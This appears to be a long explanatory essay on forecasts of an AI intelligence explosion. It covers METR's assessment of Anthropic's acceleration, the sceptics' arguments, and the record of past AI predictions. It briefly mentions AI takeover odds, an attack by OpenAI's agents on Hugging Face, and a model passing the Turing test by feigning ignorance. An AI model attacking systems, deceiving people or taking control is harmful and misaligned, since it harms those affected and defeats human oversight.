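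Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Staff had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

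The two figures still conflict less than they seem to. Research also needs computing power, and Ho and Whitfill gave it two thirds of the weight in their estimate. With that weighting and no extra computing, a workforce that really was 12 times as productive would make progress only about 2.3 times as fast.

Much of the case for acceleration comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hasn't lastingly changed. Forecasts depend on which is right, because a faster pace would keep widening the gap above the old trend, while a single jump would raise the trend line only once.

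METR listed other reasons to doubt the number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. But further automation could speed up progress even more. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. However, its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the result.

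Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed parts include the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR could disclose that its conclusions relied on this material, but not what the material was. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

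METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement. It deserves some weight, since METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and the finding surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including some at METR. But the public can't tell whether the redacted evidence would persuade a sceptic.

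### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues first separate AI's contribution from the rest. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure they use. They stress that this means far more than employees working 1.7 times as fast. With computing given two thirds of the weight, as before, effective labour would have to increase almost fivefold.

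They then estimate the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
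| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it lets further automation speed up progress, and because the AI in most of those runs already has good research taste. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, since runs that fit both figures tend to grow more slowly.

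Some forecasts extrapolate directly from the share of AI research that is already automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027. But adoption seldom follows a straight line, and the last few per cent may include the work that is hardest to automate.

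The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. An error in either would shift several dates together. Davidson's model reaches superintelligence in about a year only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

METR's range also allows for a much smaller effect. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.24. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so a result at the bottom of METR's range would not have surprised him. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

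Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people have taken it too far. He thinks forecasters who needed METR's report to take 2027 seriously should have done so months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing the same acceleration. He also notes that small differences in how fast an exponential process speeds up can produce very different dates. He therefore treats superintelligence in 2027 as a real possibility rather than the expected outcome.

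### Christiano's odds

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without publishing a model of this kind. He expects AI to begin automating AI research, as it has already begun to automate mathematics, with much faster gains in the next year or two. This could produce billions of AI agents that think faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. In the podcast he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within a year AI companies would produce systems much better than people at almost everything. The one-in-three figure is Patel's summary of his view and assumes that nobody slows down.

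Christiano also thinks that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of AI taking over would be "something like a coin flip". This estimate is easy to confuse with his forecast of timing, but it has no date attached, so someone could agree with it and expect the explosion in 2045.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. People who follow the field took his change of tone seriously because he had published little in recent years and had a reputation for caution. The lectures draw on public evidence, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. That attack is better evidence about whether people can control such systems than about how soon AI will improve itself.

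### The companies' target and the condition

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it is "making strong progress". HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that when Sam Altman announced the target in October 2025, he called it an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to meet it. The target is what OpenAI is trying to achieve, not a median forecast, and Altman attached no probability to it.

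OpenAI's target of March 2028 is nevertheless close to the independent forecasters' dates and slightly later than the AI Futures Project's. If OpenAI means a system that can do a researcher's work without help, and it meets the target, an explosion could start well before 2030. If it means a capable assistant that still needs people to choose the problems, the explosion could come much later.

The forecasters' main condition gained some practical importance when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, urged the industry in an essay of 12 September 2026 to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR was still examining his company at the time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. The AI Futures Project wants the companies to stop or slow down first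 and governments to follow with an international agreement. Christiano also thinks the companies should probably slow down now.

The people with the earliest dates assume that AI development won't slow down, but they are campaigning for a slowdown. If one began in early 2027, the intelligence explosion could arrive years later than they forecast, and the delay wouldn't show that their reasoning was wrong.

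## Why do others expect it much later, or never?

Sceptics about an intelligence explosion make three claims. Some think human-level AI is still far off because today's systems lack something essential. Others accept that AI may soon do AI research but think self-improvement won't lead to runaway growth, because each gain makes the next one harder to find. A few think nobody can date the event, whether or not it is coming. Evidence against one claim doesn't necessarily weaken the others. The progress of 2025 and 2026 has badly weakened the case that human-level AI is far off, but it has done less to weaken the argument against runaway growth.

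### The Asilomar panel and Etzioni's poll

On 21 and 22 February 2009, a few weeks before the AGI-09 survey, a very different group met at Asilomar in California to discuss the same subject. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had convened them as a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun.

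*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a report by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), describes "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. The report gives no date, vote count or detailed argument, so it is unclear whether the panel doubted that an explosion would come soon or that it would come at all. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better.

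The scepticism seems to have rested largely on the pace of AI at the time, which Horvitz and Selman said researchers openly found somewhat disappointing. Five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. He still listed common sense as an open problem. His example was a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the reader has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. Language models now answer questions like this routinely. In 2026, Horvitz and another panellist, Sheila McIlraith, signed the paper by Chan and colleagues that urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

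Oren Etzioni, who had also sat on the panel, put the question to a larger group in March 2016. AAAI sent 193 of its Fellows, an honour for long and significant contributions to AI, a single question on his behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied (41%):

| Answer | Share | People |
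|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

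They are right that the third answer isn't very informative, since it covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Anyone who shared the 2016 AI Impacts forecast of human-level AI by 2061 would probably have chosen it. The share who answered "never" is more informative. It was one in four among the Fellows, compared with nine of 21 at AGI-09, where the question was about a less demanding milestone. The society's most distinguished members were therefore less inclined to answer "never" than people at a conference devoted to building general AI, although AI had progressed for seven years between the two polls. Of the 80 Fellows, 74 didn't expect superintelligence before 2041, so its arrival before then would prove them wrong.

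### Brooks and Hofstadter in their own words

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists Brooks and Hofstadter together as people who think an explosion may happen, but probably not this century. Their own statements differ more than this grouping suggests.

In a 2008 essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Brooks wrote that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". He expected ordinary economic forces to make machines gradually more intelligent over many generations. He didn't know when they would match people, but strongly suspected it would not be before 2030. In 2018, the writer Martin Ford asked AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, and Brooks said 2200. His essay mainly disputes that the change will be sudden. Years of AI progress arriving within months would therefore count against it, but human-level AI in 2040 after steady improvement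 would not.

Hofstadter was more sceptical than the list implies, telling the same magazine in 2008 that he doubted the Singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries". He has since changed his mind. In a 2023 interview, after the release of GPT-4, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that human beings were "soon going to be eclipsed".

### Are language models the wrong path?

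Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models will not reach human-level intelligence no matter how large companies make them. In his view, text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and a system that produces one word after another cannot plan properly.

He also offered a mathematical argument in 2023. If each token that a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

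(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000, so long pieces of work would almost never be correct.

AI systems now often succeed at single research tasks that use hundreds of thousands of tokens, which contradicts this argument. The formula fails because it assumes that no error can be undone, but models that reason at length notice and correct many of their mistakes.

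LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. His alternative is a "world model", trained largely on video and other sensory data. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word, and the system uses those predictions to choose its actions. He left Meta to start a company that develops this approach. In January 2025, he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model in three to five years. A year earlier, he had said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That forecast is less extreme than his reputation suggests, since it is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050.

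Even if LeCun is right about human-level AI, a system with a poor grasp of the physical world might still be able to automate AI research. If systems built around language models did so, they would not be a dead end for self-improvement, but LeCun could still be right that robots and household tasks need something else.

In 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised METR's time horizons, arguing that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that a trend across selected software tasks provides little evidence about other work. This is a fair objection to treating a time horizon as a measure of general intelligence, but it is weaker against forecasts about software research, which is close to what METR tests.

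Marcus's broader doubts have fared worse. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Marcus can reply that recent systems also run code and use other symbolic tools, as he had long recommended, but that defends his view of how to build AI, not the expectation that progress would stall.

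Marcus has made a testable prediction in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He bet that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks, which include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. An intelligence explosion could begin even if he wins.

### Chollet's case against runaway growth

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, made a well-known case against runaway growth in intelligence in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a person raised without other people doesn't develop normal human abilities. Most of what people can do comes from the language, books and tools that earlier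 generations left them. Chollet concludes that a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon run into limits outside the brain.

He then points out that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces instruments and computers that speed up science. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years. At that rate, the workforce grows six to ten times in half a century, and all of that growth went into keeping progress steady.

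Unlike a discovery in physics, an improvement in AI software may add more researchers, in this case automated ones. The physical world may also slow AI research less than it slows physics, because an AI system can test software changes without waiting for physical processes. Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, compares AI research to mathematics and competitive programming, in which AI overtook most people within a few years once it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because it would work about ten times as fast and without stopping.

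These replies work better for AI research than for what might follow it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and coding because it can check the answers, but that it can't do such checks in many other fields. Tom Reed (2026) likewise disputes the common view that an AI superior in every field would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that general ability needs slow contact with the real world. If he is right, the loop could speed up and produce systems superhuman at AI research and mathematics but ordinary at running a hospital.

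Diminishing returns could also stop the loop within software. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, compares designing machines to playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a machine's rate of improvement grows with the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine a million times as intelligent as the starting point would then improve only about 20 times as fast as a machine twice as intelligent as the starting point. Intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth.

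The post's author finds this pattern very plausible for machine design but admits that nobody can know. That possibility is enough to refute Good's word "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that AI software behaves like chess, and the estimates of r so far, though uncertain, mostly suggest that it doesn't. Both Chollet and the Princeton author would be wrong if software progress kept speeding up while staff numbers and computing power stayed the same.

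### How strong was the loop in 2026?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors published in September 2026, turns this test into a formula. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it can do more of the searching. The authors measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

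direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.7, which is below 1, so progress fades. If 1% more capability raised the rate of discovery by 1% instead, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, which agrees with Chollet's account of science. Progress would therefore accelerate only if AI added enough to bring the total above 1.

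Cunningham and his co-authors estimated this using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied a gain of only about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive, rather than the necessary 4 times. They concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough", though they seemed to be getting stronger. They call the estimate rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

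Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from the same month, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham's figures, the gain per point would have to rise by only two thirds. The two calculations may not measure quite the same thing, but a gap this large shows how little anyone knew about the loop's strength.

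Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point and accepts that it is already superhuman in a few fields, but he doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Their time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, whereas METR measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, and people may also have stepped in when a model would eventually have succeeded.

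The low starting point matters less than it seems, because growing from 15 minutes to the roughly 500 hours in a three-month project takes only 11 doublings. If the horizon doubled every three months from July 2026, it would reach 500 hours in spring 2029. If it doubled every seven months, it would do so at the end of 2032. Naam's case for a much later date depends on the real-world horizon growing more slowly than the one on tests. He has some evidence for this, since July's results were about the same as the average for the whole period, but that period lasted only seven months and ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. His argument would be much weaker if the same records showed models finishing day-long research tasks unaided in 2027.

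### What changed after METR's report

Naam had also argued, according to Noahpinion, that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. METR has since found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so Naam's claim is out of date unless METR misread the data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the old rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

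Doubters can still point to the published part of the evidence. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Ord also arrives at 1.4, by treating Claude Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that these scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main grounds. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to undermine the finding when he tested it on public data, but the results convinced him.

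Most of the people who publicly changed their minds were not sceptics about an explosion. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up, now thinks superintelligence within one or two years is considerably more likely. Shlegeris gives it about a one-in-three chance within a year. Naam has not changed his view, and argued in a follow-up post that large groups of AI agents working together are less effective than many people believe. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also remain doubtful, because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

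Cunningham and Parker Whitfill helped write both the September paper and METR's assessment. The two are compatible because Anthropic's computing power was still growing while METR measured the doubled pace, so the finding doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself without that growth.

Cotra takes an imminent explosion seriously, but she describes how diminishing returns could still prove the sceptics right. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to speed up researchers by a growing factor just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that this factor is already about ten. If Anthropic's progress fell back towards its old rate in 2027 even though its models kept improving, diminishing returns would be the likely reason. A rise to four or five times the old rate without much more computing power would largely undermine Naam's and Chollet's arguments.

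### Can anyone date it?

Some people decline to give a date. Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom's statement in *Superintelligence* that his argument doesn't depend on predicting "with any precision" when a breakthrough might occur. They also recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

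Gaps in the evidence give this position some support. Cunningham and his co-authors list basic facts that outsiders lack, such as how fast algorithms improve inside the companies and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw far more of this information than anyone else outside Anthropic, and its estimate of the current acceleration still ranged from 1.3 to 3. Any forecast of when that acceleration will become an explosion starts from this estimate, so it must be even less certain.

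The view that nobody can date an explosion would weaken if companies published these figures and independent forecasters then converged on a narrow range of dates that held up. Until then, it counts equally against Kurzweil's 2045, Brooks's 2200 and the dates in 2027, so it gives no grounds for confidence that an explosion is far away.

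## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Every predicted date for human-level AI or an intelligence explosion that has already passed was too early. Forecasts of particular abilities, however, have recently proved too late. The median respondent at the AGI-09 conference gave even odds that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2040, but a language model passed short Turing tests in 2025. In 2022, published AI researchers expected several abilities to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT displayed them within months.

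The first record can show only forecasts that were too early, because a forecast that is too late can't be proved wrong until the event happens. Someone who said in 1970 that human-level AI would come in 2300 may turn out to be much further off than Good was, but the error won't show until human-level AI arrives.

### Dates that have passed

Good gave four forecasts in eleven years. Muehlhauser (2016) collected them while checking early predictions against their original sources.

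| Year | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

All four dates passed without such a machine. Each of the three forecasts that named a year put it about twenty years away, although Good had more than a decade of new evidence by the last one.

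Other founders of the field also expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The evidence for some famous failed forecasts is weaker. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found clear errors elsewhere in the article. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that this was a prediction of human-level AI, since Simon went on to list jobs that people would keep. That argument is only partly convincing, because Simon based the list on comparative advantage, which can leave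 people with work even if machines are better at everything.

A missed date is weaker evidence of poor judgment when the forecaster gave a probability. Good's "more probable than not" could have meant 60%, and well-calibrated 60% forecasts are wrong four times in ten.

### The twenty-year habit

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined whether other forecasters also tend to name a date about twenty years ahead. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker or stronger kind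 of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) gave dates 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. So did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The rest were widely scattered. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years for the experts and 27 for the others, excluding dates after 2100.

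Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not visibly improve these forecasts. Experts contradict one another by fifty years, so many of the individual dates must be badly wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that the average could still be informative. However, the 95 dates are less independent than they look. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed in 2011–12.

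Honest forecasting can produce the same cluster, so the pattern doesn't prove that forecasters choose dates near enough to be interesting and far enough away to be safe. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing that changes this, will always say it has a 50% chance of arriving within about 23 years. Such forecasts could also still be right. A person who said "in 16 to 25 years" in 2012 was naming 2028 to 2037, which is where many current forecasts fall.

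### Where AI Impacts disagrees

AI Impacts cut the same collection from 95 entries to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing entries. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also interprets the statements differently, recording the first year by which a person's words imply that AI is more likely than not to exist. The median of those years is 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method for both versions of the data.

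Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same spread of waiting times, from forecast to predicted date, as their whole set of predictions. They inferred that recent forecasts probably share the old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference fails because forecasts with short waiting times come due first.

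To see why, suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one forecaster predicted a wait of ten years, another twenty and a third thirty. By 2012, six of the twelve forecasts have failed: three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. Shorter forecasts are overrepresented among the failures even though forecasting habits never changed. If failed predictions have the same mix of short and long waits as the whole set, recent forecasters must have been behaving somewhat differently from earlier ones.

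Forecasting habits seem to have changed early and then settled. All six pre-1980 predictions in the reduced set gave a wait below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits. AI Impacts counts this as evidence that forecasters weren't responding to events, but only weak evidence, for the reason the 3% example illustrates.

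The other disagreement is about whether any group stands out. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* separates AGI researchers from other AI researchers, whom Armstrong and Sotala had counted together as experts. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap also doesn't show which group was more accurate, because neither date has arrived.

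### Rescue within a lifetime

Critics sometimes accuse forecasters of predicting that the Singularity will come just early enough to save them from death. The journalist Kevin Kelly stated this suspicion as a law, which he named after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the writer Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point* defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true in the forecaster's lifetime. The law holds that favourable predictions about future technology tend to fall at that point.

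Maes looked at people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy, and the two reportedly matched every time. Nobody kept the data, so the result can't be checked.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied. Only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen in that range by chance, so the excess is small.

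AI Impacts tested the law differently, by correlating forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the law held, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero.

Both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself stop anyone from dying. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that wishful thinking could be stronger for events that might prevent death, such as mind copying or the Singularity. Kelly did a small search of Singularity predictions and found only that many people expected it within their lifetime. The claim therefore fails for most of the dates in the collection but is unsettled for forecasts like Kurzweil's 2045, in which people merge with machines.

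### Why expertise helps so little

Psychologists have found that experts perform best when they repeat a task often, learn quickly whether they were right, can break the problem into parts, and can analyse it objectively. A weather forecaster can check a prediction of rain the next day and try again, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may retire before learning the answer, and cannot practise on repeated cases because the first arrival of such AI happens only once. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that people expect and tolerate some error.

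They also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that gets done if enough people and money go into it, and managers can predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, which is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely predict when someone will solve a famous open problem. Forecasters who rely on hardware treat human-level AI as grind, but few forecasters in the collection had argued that no new insight was needed.

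The 2014 paper adds two cases that show how hard it is to pick the right expert beforehand. People who had built computers and founded information theory proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Their proposal was careful and well organised, and they expected significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement from one summer's work. Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in 1965, but he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and identified ambiguity in language as a major obstacle. A sensible reader at the time would have wrongly trusted the proposal over Dreyfus. But Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities, which was a bigger mistake than any in the proposal.

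To improve forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala recommend splitting the problem into parts, building a model and testing it on intermediate results. The AI Futures Project does this and has received feedback within months, including from comparisons of *AI 2027* with events. So far, that feedback covers only the early steps, and no forecaster has yet been able to check a model's predictions about what follows full automation.

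### Kurzweil's marks for 2009

Kurzweil is one of the few forecasters with a long list of predictions whose dates have passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided that description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order. The volunteers made 531 assessments. They had to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

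| Grade | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

By that count, 42% of the predictions were more true than false. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions (94%) correct in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

The difference in the lists' lengths can't explain most of the gap. Even if Kurzweil's second review had missed 25 statements and all of them were false, he would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%. The grading standards probably matter more. Armstrong and his co-authors told the volunteers that a prediction had to be useful to someone in 1999 who was planning for the future, so sounding prescient in 2009 wasn't enough. Kurzweil was more forgiving, and said the predictions marked wrong "were not all wrong".

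Kurzweil's wording left room for both readings. For example, he predicted that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Volunteer computing projects did harvest idle machines, but whether they matched a brain depends on how much computing power a brain is estimated to have, and Kurzweil's own estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

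The authors consider 42% impressive for statements this specific, and it supports Kurzweil's practice of extending trends in computing. They are less impressed by his self-assessment, because he marks most of his errors as successes and so can't learn much from them. They therefore advise trusting his model more than his judgement. The model has been only partly tested as a basis for his 2029 and 2045 forecasts. The 2009 statements covered what computers would do and how people would use them ten years on, while his 2045 date also needs computing prices to fall much faster than they had before.

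### The AGI-09 milestones

Three of the four milestones from the 2009 conference arguably arrived before their median forecast dates, depending on how strictly one reads each question.

| Milestone | Median 50% year | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | Almost certainly met as a written exam, by about 2023 |
| Turing test | 2040 | Met in five-minute conversations in 2025, unsettled for an hour |
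| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Arguable |
| Superhuman AI | 2045, with massive new funding | Not met |

The best evidence on the Turing test comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The study covered 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games.

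Several respondents at AGI-09 had said that a machine would have to hide its superiority to pass the Turing test. The model did this largely by adopting a persona. Jones and Bergen observed that some interrogators took a mistake or a gap in knowledge as a sign of humanity, so a model has to feign ignorance to convince them.

A chatbot can fool an interrogator for five minutes much more easily than for an hour. The survey team had recommended the hour-long version to those who asked. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, and in 61% of games the interrogator made small talk. Interrogators who said something bizarre or tried to override the chatbot's instructions did best, but few thought of doing so. An hour would give them time to find such methods.

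According to *Who are you?* (2026), a study of machines that imitate particular people, Turing mentioned the five-minute format only in a separate forecast for around the year 2000, not as part of his test. He expected that by then an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that mark in 2025 even without a persona, as interrogators identified it correctly in 64% of those games.

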